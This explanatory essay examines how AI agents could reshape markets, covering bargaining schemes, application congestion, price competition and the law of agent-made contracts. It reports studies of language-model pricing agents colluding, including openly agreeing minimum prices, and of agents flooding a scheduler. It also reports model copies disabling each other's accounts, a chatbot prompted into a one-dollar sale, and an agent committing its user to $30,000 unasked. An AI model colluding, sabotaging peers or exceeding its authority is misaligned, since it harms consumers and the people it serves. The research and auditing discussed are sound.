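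Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that personal agents could make such bargains routine. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a delivery truck's agent sees a higher charge for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs a clear road to the hospital, everyone's agents drop their charges.

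A dispute between two neighbours is a simpler test. Leo wants to play the drums on weekday evenings, which is worth $30 an evening to him. Mia, who lives upstairs and gets up at four, would want at least $50 an evening to put up with it. If Mia has a right to quiet, Leo won't offer enough, so he doesn't play. If Leo has a right to play, Mia can pay him, say, $40 to stop. The building is quiet either way, which was Coase's point. But over 20 evenings a month, the second arrangement costs Mia $800. Their agents can't settle who holds the right, because that decides which neighbour has something to sell. Krier's truck pays the residents, which assumes they have a right to clean air.

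Paying for silence also rewards noise. If Leo collects $800 a month for not drumming, the man next door may buy a trumpet.

Coase's result fails if Mia has only $20 an evening to spare. She would still refuse to sell her quiet for less than $50, but she can't buy it from Leo, who wants $30. So whether she gets quiet depends on whether the law gives her the right to it. For matters that affect a whole community, Krier would have agents switch from money to voting, with one vote each. That would stop rich residents from outbidding poor ones, but it wouldn't help Mia if most of the building can't hear the drums.

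Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose giving everyone the same budget in a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources. The idea is based on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory of fair shares. It mainly concerns resources like computing power, but it could work in a block of flats. With 100 tokens a month, Mia could spend most of hers on quiet weekday evenings while Leo bought Saturday afternoons. The auction succeeds if nobody would rather have another tenant's hours and leftover tokens. Tomašev and colleagues concede that better agents may still bid better, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

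Deals that need many people's consent can fail when some hold out for more money. Say a tenant would pay $300 to hold a late party, and each of ten neighbours would accept $20. Since $200 would satisfy everyone, the party should go ahead. But a neighbour who expects the other nine to take $20 can demand $120. If two neighbours try this, the party costs $400 and the tenant gives up.

Krier's remedy is a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the least they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for everyone. He argues that members then gain nothing by inflating their figures, which is true for most of them but not for whoever enters the highest figure. If nobody may receive less than their minimum, the highest figure sets the payment. A neighbour who would accept $20 could enter $30, and the host would still pay the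 full $300.

A deal is harder to reach when more neighbours are involved. In 1990, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite extended Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on two-person bargaining to larger groups, showing that when everyone has a veto and keeps their own valuation private, the chance of a deal generally shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Krier also proposes charging people a percentage of whatever price they claim. At 5%, a neighbour whose real price was $20 would pay $1 for claiming it and $6 for claiming $120. The bluff could gain her $100, so it would still be worth trying if it worked more than about one time in twenty. A parent with a sick baby who really wanted $200 would have to pay $10 to claim it. Krier also suggests making anyone who vetoes a project compensate the people who lose out because of the veto. This would discourage bluffing, but neighbours would no longer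 have a right to peace if they had to pay to keep it.

The price Mia puts on quiet can also reveal private information. A high price at two in the afternoon suggests that she works nights, and a low one may suggest that she needs money. Krier mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. These could hide Mia's reasons, but Leo would still learn something from whether she accepted his offer.

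Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose payments that don't require anyone to disclose private information. Each participant pays according to how far their activity exceeds the average, at a rate tied to an overall result everyone can observe. In a large building where flats average four hours of loud music a week, a flat that plays ten hours would pay for six, and a silent flat would be paid for four. The payments cancel out, and nobody has to state what quiet is worth to them. But with only two flats, the average is a poor guide to how much either neighbour minds the noise.

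Putting a price on a nuisance can also make people less considerate. In a study published as *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six of ten Israeli day-care centres fine parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended, apparently because parents now saw lateness as something they could buy. Leo, who might have stopped at nine out of politeness, could feel entitled to play for all the time he had paid for.

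Krier's scheme looks most workable between a few parties whose rights are already clear. If the lease guarantees quiet after eight, Leo's agent could easily buy an extra hour on his birthday.

### When everyone sends ten applications

Agents make it so easy to contact others that people may do so too often. In a hypothetical city, 5,000 job seekers each apply for one job, and each of the 100 employers gets 50 applications but has time to read only 20. An application therefore has a 40% chance of being read. If the job seekers then use agents to apply for ten jobs each, every employer gets 500 applications and still reads 20, so the chance falls to 4%.

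Someone who sends ten applications can expect employers to read 0.4 of them, the same as she could expect from a single application before. But if she alone went back to sending one, that application would have only a 4% chance of being read. Sending twenty would raise the expected number read to 0.8, so she has a reason to send even more.

Employers lose as well. When people applied for one job, they presumably chose the one they wanted most, so an employer's 20 applications all came from people who put that job first. Now only about two in 20 do. Economists call this kind of overcrowding congestion.

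There are early signs of such a market in hiring, though they are hard to interpret. In June 2025, the New York Times reported in *Employers Are Buried in A.I.-Generated Résumés* that applications on LinkedIn had risen by more than 45% in a year. A weak job market would also increase applications, and the total doesn't show how many AI wrote. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Matching Efficiency*, Emma Wiles and John Horton (2025) studied an online labour platform that offered some employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. Those employers posted more jobs but didn't make more hires, so some workers probably spent time applying for jobs that nobody filled.

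Shahidi and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithmic help with applications makes individual job seekers significantly more likely to get hired. Both findings can be true, because help gives an applicant an edge over rivals without it, and that edge disappears when every applicant has help.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a more extreme case. In this experiment, the company asked agents to get computing jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one in 20,000. Nothing stopped the agents from sending more requests, and each one took almost no effort.

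### Fees, limits and proof of identity

A fee is the obvious remedy. If a reading is worth $50 to an applicant, then an application with a 4% chance is worth $2. People will keep applying until the chance is worth no more than the price of another application:

(20/*N*) × $50 = fee, so *N* = $1,000/fee

Here *N* is the number of applications for each job. At 10 cents an application, which might cover an agent's running costs, *N* could reach 10,000. A $5 fee reduces it to 200, and a $20 fee returns it to the original 50. In every case, applicants spend a total of $1,000, the full value to them of the 20 readings. A fee at least goes to someone, whereas money spent on computing is wasted. But a $20 fee would also keep out people who can't afford it, who may need the job most.

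Websites are already experimenting with fees to address a related problem. Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages.

A limit on applications applies equally to rich and poor and costs applicants nothing. Economists use a mild version in their job market. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let each candidate send a signal of interest to two employers. Candidates can still apply anywhere, but employers can tell from the signals who is serious.

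Limits work only if each person counts once. Otherwise, someone with a limit of three applications can open ten accounts and send thirty, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Shahidi and colleagues point out that requiring a login doesn't prevent this, because someone whose account is banned can open another. Stronger systems try to prove that each account belongs to a different human. One, from the World Foundation, scans people's irises. Such systems can protect privacy, but they need mass adoption to be of much use, and a job site that required an eye scan would turn away many honest applicants.

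Employers could instead use their own agents to read all 500 applications. This need not hurt applicants, since Shahidi and colleagues mention a study in which job seekers interviewed by AI had better outcomes than those interviewed by people. But it moves the congestion to the next stage, because a manager who can meet only five people still has to rely on the agent's choice of five. Applicants' agents would also start writing applications to suit the employer's agent.

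### Why cheaper search may not lower prices

If two shops sell identical kettles that cost them $20 each, and every buyer's agent compares both prices, each shop gains by undercutting the other until the price is close to $20. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Large price differences between sellers persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected it to push prices in general toward cost.

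One reason is that products differ. An old book on beekeeping might sell for $5 in a local shop because none of the shop's regular customers keeps bees. Online, a beekeeper who would gladly pay $40 can find it, so the seller may ask $30. Easier search has raised the price sixfold and made both buyer and seller better off. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could increase price differences further by matching people even better with things they particularly like.

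Agents could also reveal enough about the people they represent for sellers to charge each person a different price. For example, suppose a seller's headphones cost $40 each to make, and three customers would pay up to $60, $90 and $120. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, $90 is the most profitable. The table compares that with two alternatives.

| Arrangement | Customers who buy | Seller's profit | Customers' total gain |
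|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $90 | 2 | $100 | $30 |
| A personal price for each customer | 3 | $150 | $0 |
| Agents refuse to pay more than $60 | 3 | $60 | $90 |

Personal prices raise the total gain from $130 to $150, because the customer with $60 can now buy, but the seller takes the whole $150. A rival seller would change this, since each seller could use personal discounts to attract the other's customers. Customers' agents can also withhold information, though the experiments with headphone buyers suggest they find this difficult.

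The last row simplifies an idea that Hadfield and Koh discuss, in which an agent deliberately biases its recommendations to push a monopolist's price down. This works only if the seller believes the agent's threat to refuse. When the price is $90, the agent of the customer who values the headphones at $120 has to turn down a $30 gain. A single agent that did this would just leave its principal without headphones. A company whose agents served all three customers could make the threat credible, but it would have considerable market power itself.

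Sellers may also try to make their prices harder to compare, a tactic called obfuscation. A shop can advertise a kettle for $25 and add $10 for handling at the checkout, which works on shoppers who don't have the patience to fill in a second shop's forms. An agent can go through every checkout and compare the totals. Sellers could respond by giving the full price only over the phone or after a login, or by bundling the kettle with a warranty that no rival sells. They could also exploit weaknesses specific to agents, such as the great weight GPT-4.1 gave to small differences in ratings in the mock shop.

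Agents' mistakes can also affect prices. If half of 1,000 shoppers want oat milk and half want almond, and each agent has the same small chance of confusing the two, the errors roughly cancel out and each drink still gets about 500 orders. But if the agents all run on a model that orders oat for one almond drinker in ten and never makes the opposite mistake, oat milk gets 550 orders and almond 450. Oat milk becomes more expensive and farmers plant more oats, although nobody's tastes have changed. Hadfield and Koh warn that such errors could stop prices from reflecting what people want. But they also describe an economic model in which systematic errors leave shoppers better off, because sellers lower their prices by more than enough to make up for the bad choices.

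### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers' agents can also keep prices high by learning not to compete. Suppose two cafés each spend $2 to make a cup of coffee, and a hundred customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper but won't pay more than $4. If both cafés charge $4, each sells 50 cups and earns $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $3.90, it sells all 100 cups and earns $190 that day. But if the other starts a price war the next morning that leaves neither with any profit, the café that cut its price has earned $190 over the two days, less than the $200 it would have earned by staying at $4. Both can therefore keep charging $4 without ever discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

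Fast agents strengthen this effect. A café whose rival responds within a minute gets only a minute's worth of extra customers from a price cut. Having more sellers weakens the effect. With eight cafés, each earns only $25 a day at $4, so one that cuts its price stays ahead for a week.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that simple programs could learn to collude by trial and error. Each program began with no knowledge of the market and tried different prices. It kept a running score of how well each price worked given the previous round's prices, and increasingly chose the one with the highest score. Two such programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, although neither had been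 programmed to punish price cuts. Both then gradually raised their prices again. However, the learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far longer than most sellers could wait.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. They told the agents to pursue long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, yet prices soon rose well above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. The agents' written plans suggested that prices rose partly because the agents were trying to avoid price wars.

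There is also some evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely in 2017. Where a station had one or two local rivals, margins rose only if the station and all its rivals had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used it. Still, the result is hard to explain by better cost control, which would have helped a station even if its rivals had not adopted the software.

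High prices may sometimes come from poor learning rather than strategy. Hadfield and Koh describe research in which programs collude because they explore too little. A café's program might try a low price on a rainy day, do badly, and never try it again. Making the programs experiment more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. That remedy may not carry over to language models, because their training data already includes information about price wars.

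Anthropic tested newer models in a pricing game with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they used the public listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

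The open agreement on minimum prices is strong evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would charge identical prices even if they competed fiercely. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far those prices were above the wholesale price of 10, which Anthropic doesn't report. All the agents were versions of Claude, so the experiment doesn't show how readily they would have colluded with another company's model.

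Messages between agents can help an investigator detect collusion, but only together with evidence of its effects. *Colosseum* (2026) presents a method for auditing groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate. It measures how much a secret coalition gains from colluding, and separately uses a language model to judge the agents' messages. Using both should help distinguish agents that only talk about colluding from those that profit by it.

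Hadfield and Koh also suggest that one company could sell pricing agents to every café in the street. Agents that happened to keep prices high would earn their owners more, so they would sell well, and the cafés would never need to communicate to keep prices high.

A marketplace could counter this by giving extra prominence to sellers who lower their prices, as Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) suggest. If an app sent customers to the first café to cut its price, and kept doing so for a week even after the other café matched the cut, the first café would earn $190 a day for seven days instead of one. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices.

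### Agents that all act alike

Copies of the same model tend to do the same thing, which explains several of Anthropic's results. When 30 agents started building a game together, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if nobody does, the agents settled on one strategy and all betrayed one another at the same moment. Their similarity helped them keep prices up in the pricing game, but it left them all worse off in this one.

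Agents in a real market would vary more than these agents did, because they would have different instructions and histories and often different models. Anthropic still expects them to vary less than people would. Less variation makes shortages and crashes more likely because many agents can make the same mistake at once, just as a hundred café owners who share a forecast that is too high all order too much bread.

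Agents also struggle to pool what each of them knows, which is one of the main things markets do. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts they all had pointed to the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and together these pointed to the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of people make the same mistake, because they tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

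In another test, three copies of a model were each told to convert the same software to a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They mistook one another for saboteurs, and some disabled the others' accounts or wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their work. Over 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while in most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all. Even the strongest models often locked the others out before making peace. Two shopping agents competing for the last hotel room have fewer ways to hurt each other, but they too might mistake a rival's ordinary bid for an attack.

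Agents can divide work successfully when they don't depend much on one another. Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and gave them a forum where they could share findings. They found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. However, the group used about four times as much computing and could search more widely. In the parts of the code that both searched, the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computing. *CooperBench* (2026) found that on tasks whose parts depend on each other, cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. Its results date from January, and newer models seem better at merging their work.

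Tomašev and colleagues worry about such failures spreading from agents' markets to everyone else's. They describe markets by their permeability, or how easily events inside them affect the outside economy. If delivery companies' agents traded road space for ordinary money and all sold at once, the sudden crash could bankrupt a haulier within minutes. If they traded in a separate currency, and people had to approve large exchanges into dollars, the crash would mostly disrupt deliveries. Complete separation would make the market useless, because the agents have to deal in real roads and parcels. Partial separation is also difficult to arrange, because no single company controls the market's permeability and any of them might gain by letting its own agent trade for money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a highly permeable market to emerge by default.

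### Matching thousands of people at once

Agents also make it practical to use some market designs that demand too much of people. One would let job candidates ask awkward questions safely. A woman may worry, for example, that asking about maternity leave will count against her. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every question the law allows and to pass on only the relevant answers. Every candidate's agent would then ask about maternity leave, so the question would reveal nothing about any of them.

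A more ambitious design replaces applications altogether. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley (1962) invented the deferred acceptance algorithm for problems such as matching students with colleges. Each candidate ranks the jobs and each employer ranks the candidates. Take three candidates and three employers with one job each:

| Candidate | Ranking of jobs | Employer | Ranking of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
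| Dina | Clinic, bakery, library | Clinic | Emil, Farah, Dina |
| Emil | Clinic, library, bakery | Bakery | Dina, Farah, Emil |
| Farah | Bakery, clinic, library | Library | Dina, Emil, Farah |

The software then works through these steps:

1. Dina and Emil propose to the clinic, and Farah proposes to the bakery. The clinic keeps Emil for now and rejects Dina. The bakery keeps Farah for now.
2. Dina proposes to the bakery, which prefers her and drops Farah.
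3. Farah proposes to the clinic, which prefers Emil and rejects her.
4. Farah proposes to the library, which accepts her. Nobody has any proposals left to make, so the matches become final.

Farah gets her last choice, but she can't improve on it because the bakery and the clinic both prefer the person they have. Gale and Shapley proved that the final matching is always stable, which means that no candidate and employer would both rather have each other than their own match. Candidates can't do better by lying about their rankings, so their agents don't need to bluff as they do when haggling, though employers can sometimes gain by lying.

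A version of this algorithm already assigns new doctors to US hospitals. Most labour markets don't use it, mainly because it requires full rankings, and nobody would rank 1,000 jobs by hand. An agent could rank them all from a paragraph about what its principal wants, and an employer's agent could do the same with 5,000 candidates. The matching would also avoid congestion, because proposals would take place inside the software. Nobody would have to read 500 applications, and a candidate would gain nothing by sending more.

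The main weakness is that agents may rank the options wrongly. In Project Swap, agents often misjudged which books their principals would prefer, and jobs have more features than books. A matching that is stable according to the agents' rankings may turn out to be unstable when people meet. Emil might hate the clinic, while the library would happily have taken him instead of Farah. New doctors reduce this problem by visiting hospitals before ranking them, but interviews take everyone's time and can also become congested.

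The basic algorithm also treats pay and hours as fixed. Shahidi and colleagues are optimistic that agents will get better at discovering preferences, for instance by noticing that a home buyer keeps choosing houses near parks. A cautious platform could first use the algorithm to choose five interviews for each candidate instead of one job. After the interviews, it could ask both sides for new rankings and compare them with the agents' rankings to judge how much to trust the agents next time.

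## Who is bound by an agent's decision and who pays for its mistakes

A candidate whose agent misjudges a job can still turn down the interview, but a contract is harder to get out of. Sebastian Heyneman's agent secured him a speaking slot at Davos for $30,000, which he didn't have. He needed to know whether he had a contract, whether he could undo it, and whether anyone else would have to bear the loss.

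The agent ran on software from Tasklet, which helps businesses automate routine tasks. Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions, and that the company doesn't recommend these systems for shopping. CBS News, which took the story from the New York Times, doesn't report what the agent wrote to the organisers, so any legal answer has to be conditional.

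### Why software is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under their control. A program is not a person and can't agree to anything. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, therefore treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

This matters most when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Suppose Heyneman had sent a human assistant with a limit of $5,000 and she had agreed to pay $30,000. He would owe the money only if his own words or conduct had given the organisers good reason to think she had the authority. Otherwise, the organisers could claim against her for making a promise she had no authority to make. If he did have to pay, he could sue her for ignoring the limit. If the agent were software, neither he nor the organisers could sue it.

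The law attributes a program's acts to a person. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for US states, drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The conference reasoned that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. It also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the act accordingly. Every state except New York has adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

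The user of an AI agent can have less protection than someone who hires a human. In France, the Civil Code has governed mandates between people since 1804, and a human agent cannot act beyond the mandate. But an AI agent is not a person, as Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* points out, so its user probably could not invoke that rule.

### Whether a contract exists

Under section 14 of the US act, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* puts the rule into state law in almost the same words. The drafters explained that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. Heyneman couldn't get out of the contract just by showing that he never saw the price.

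He could still argue that the two sides hadn't reached a deal. The act leaves ordinary contract law in place, under which asking what a slot costs is not the same as accepting it. If the agent wrote "we would love to take part, please send the paperwork", a court might find that it had only opened negotiations.

In July 2024, the United Nations body for trade law, UNCITRAL, adopted a newer text, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025). It binds nobody until a country enacts it. It expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, whereas the American drafters mostly had preset programs in mind.

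Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action to someone. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL's guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. In the Davos case, all of these probably point to Heyneman, even though Tasklet supplied the software. An unexpected result does not on its own change who the action is attributed to.

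Attribution establishes only whose act it was. Other rules determine whether that person has to pay, and the guide leaves users free to bring claims against the company that provides the system.

### Undoing a mistake

Section 10 of the US act lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1 on a website that gives her no chance to check or correct the order. She can cancel if she promptly tells the shop, follows its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop's terms can't remove this right.

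If her agent orders ten, she doesn't have that right. The statute's drafters limited it to errors by individuals and treated an agent's error as a system error. She might still get out of the order if she followed an error-detection procedure that she and the shop had agreed on, and the shop didn't follow it but would have caught the error if it had. Otherwise, she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

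Under US law, one party's mistake usually undoes a contract only if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. If an agent pays $300,000 for a $30,000 slot, the organisers should notice the error. But if they ask for $30,000 and the agent agrees, they have no reason to suspect that its user can't afford that price.

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, which countries can leave out when they enact the rest, takes a similar approach. The other side can't rely on an automated action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Heyneman would probably fail on both points, because he asked for a slot without setting a price ceiling and the organisers had no reason to suspect that he had a limit in mind.

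A written mandate could change that, because if the organisers had seen a signed document limiting the agent to $5,000, they could hardly claim that they expected its user to pay $30,000. The agent could show the document after the two sides had settled on a price but before the deal became binding, to avoid revealing the limit while haggling.

Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they sometimes don't need to prove a mistake. This right would help a family whose agent signed the wrong broadband contract, though the family might have to pay for any service already used. It wouldn't help Heyneman, because it doesn't cover business purchases. The US has no general equivalent for online shopping.

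### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The best-known judgment on mistakes in trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded using a program that normally set its prices from market data. B2C2's programmer had also set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, in case there was too little data.

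In April 2017, a fault cut the exchange Quoine off from outside prices. Its software began automatically closing some customers' positions, buying ether for them from B2C2 at a fallback price about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. Since the programs had no knowledge of their own, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, a key question was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake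 would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. The majority found that he hadn't.

Quoine's argument was also weak because, as Asia Law Network explains, the majority thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts. The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Since the price was 250 times the market rate, such a trader would obviously have thought there had been a mistake.

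The majority's test suits a program that follows a fixed formula, because its programmer can usually explain why it will offer a given price. The test is harder to apply to a language model. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses systems that act without human involvement and can produce different outputs from the same input.

Suppose a woman tells her agent to sell a bicycle, and a buyer's agent offers $2,000 by mistake instead of $200. Her agent accepts at once. Neither she nor the engineers who built the model know about the error, but her agent's log may contain the line "the buyer has probably added a zero". A court that considered only what people knew would let her keep the money, which would reward sellers for not reading their agents' logs.

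Lord Mance's approach would give the more sensible result here. Under it, the court considers what a reasonable person would have thought of the offer, so it doesn't have to find a human who noticed the error. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to establish a user's state of mind, but left the matter to judges.

### When a company's chatbot misinforms a customer

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused his refund request.

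In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt, a customer, C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal said Air Canada was in effect arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. The airline had to take reasonable care that the information on its website was accurate, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal also didn't expect customers to check one part of the site against another.

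The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned information given carelessly rather than a contract the chatbot had made. Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot was also reasonable. By contrast, in December 2023 a man prompted a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot in California to agree to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. He knew no dealer would make that offer, so he would have had little chance of enforcing it.

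Moffatt would probably have been worse off if his own agent had misread the policy. Air Canada wouldn't have given him wrong information, so he would have had to bear the loss or claim against the agent's supplier.

### Do the legal frameworks exist?

In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* repeated the statement in October while covering the company's talks with law firms about how agents should negotiate. The Financial Times first reported the talks on 18 October, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 与律所商讨 AI 代理谈判规则*. The Financial Times report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's plans, and Anthropic declined to comment.

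The statement is wrong about contract law, because US states have had rules on contracts between programs for a quarter of a century. It is more accurate about the rules on suppliers and on how agents should behave towards one another.

| Question | What existing law provides | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Can software form a contract? | Yes, under the US act and UNCITRAL's model law | Very little |
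| Whose act is it? | Usually the user's | Cases where the supplier controls most of the agent's choices |
| Can the user undo an error? | Often only if the other side knew or should have known | How to judge knowledge when a language model made the deal |
| Can the user claim against the supplier? | Sometimes, under contract or consumer law | How good an agent has to be, and which losses count |
| How should agents treat each other? | Fraud remains illegal | How hard they may push and when they must check with their users |

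Anthropic's talks mostly concern the last row. Until legislators act, Clubic observes, the companies that design the agents write those rules.

### What consumer authorities expect

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance in March 2026 stating that a business is responsible for what its AI agents do when dealing with customers, as it is for its staff, even if another company built the agent. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court. An airline that tried Air Canada's argument in Britain could therefore face a fine far larger than the cost of one refund.

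A person dealing with an agent may need to know that it is AI and who is paying it, and the law treats these disclosures separately. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless it's obvious. EU consumer law requires traders to disclose when sellers have paid for a higher place in search results, and the UK has a similar rule. The rules on paid rankings fit an agent that shows its user five televisions, but they fit less well when the agent buys one without showing her a list.

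In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people to prove in court that an AI system had harmed them. The EU's revised product liability rules, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, count software as a product, but they cover only injury, damage to property and loss of data. If an agent merely spends too much, as Heyneman's did, the user can't claim the money under those rules.

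European consumers may have a better claim under EU rules that require digital services to work as promised and as users can reasonably expect. The rules can apply even if the user provides personal data instead of paying, so they could cover a free agent. A user could demand a repair or end the contract, but whether she also gets compensation depends on national law. She would still have to show that the agent was defective, and its choice of a dull but working television may not be enough.

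None of these rules creates a general duty for an agent's supplier to put the user first.

### How payment systems record a mandate

In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol, which uses digital signatures to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The user's phone uses a secret key to generate a code from a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If someone changes even one digit of the document afterwards, the check fails.

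Suppose a shopper wants running shoes and is there to approve the purchase. In Google's first version, it works like this:

1. The shop puts the shoes, the price and the delivery terms in a digital cart and signs it, which commits the shop to that offer.
2. The shopper checks the cart on her own device and signs it too.
3. The shop verifies her signature before it fulfils the order.
4. The card network and her bank receive a separate record, which tells them that an agent took part and whether she was present.

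If a shopper won't be present for a purchase, she signs an "intent mandate" beforehand. It might authorise her agent to buy black running shoes in her size for up to $100 before Friday. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it shows the shop the mandate. If the shop isn't sure the shoes qualify, it can ask her to confirm.

In a dispute, these records can settle some questions quickly. If the agent paid $140, the bank can compare the receipt with the $100 limit. If the shop signed a cart with black shoes but sent red ones, the shop made the error. If the mandate was for "comfortable shoes" and the shoes hurt her feet, the signatures prove only that she signed a vague instruction.

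Stripe and OpenAI developed a system that gives the agent a payment token valid at only one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. This keeps the agent from overspending, but the token isn't evidence of what the shopper asked for. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent's identity, but the shop may still not know whether the user wanted the purchase.

A payment limit may also take effect too late. If Heyneman's agent had accepted the Davos slot by email, he could have owed $30,000 before any card was involved. Even if his bank refused the payment, the organisers could still sue him for it. To prevent this, the limit has to cover what an agent agrees to in messages as well as what it spends.

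### American Express and Best Buy

Suppose an agent buys a $1,000 television that can't play the video formats its user needs. If the agent bought it at Best Buy, the shop's terms treat the purchase as the user's own, Realtid reports. American Express has announced that it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error if they use agents the company has specified. Stripe also offers some cover.

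| | Relationship it governs | Who bears the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best Buy's terms | Shopper and shop | The shopper, unless she can return the television or has another legal right |
| American Express's protection | Cardholder and card company | American Express at first, if the customer, the agent and the error all qualify |

Both can apply to the same purchase. The shopper would still have a contract with Best Buy, and American Express would cover her loss. American Express's agreements with Best Buy and the agent's supplier would determine whether it could then recover the money from either of them.

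Without special cover, an ordinary credit card may not protect a cardholder from her agent's mistakes. US law limits her liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but if she gave the agent her card and told it to shop, she probably authorised the purchase. The limit would more likely apply if a thief took over the agent.

It is also unclear what "AI agent error" includes. Buying a television for more than the customer's stated limit surely counts. But if she asked for "a good TV" and the agent chose one that lacked the right formats, American Express could blame her instruction. A signed mandate would make the first error easy to prove but would not settle the second case.

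Placing the loss on the shopper is simpler for the shop, which didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it. It also gives the shopper a reason to set limits on the agent, but she can't improve its software. Suppose the agent's supplier could add a check that costs $1 per purchase and cuts the chance of a $100 mistake from 5% to 2%. The check would save shoppers an average of $3 per purchase. If they bear the losses and can't compare error rates, the supplier has little reason to add it. The supplier would add the check if it had to pay for the mistakes itself.

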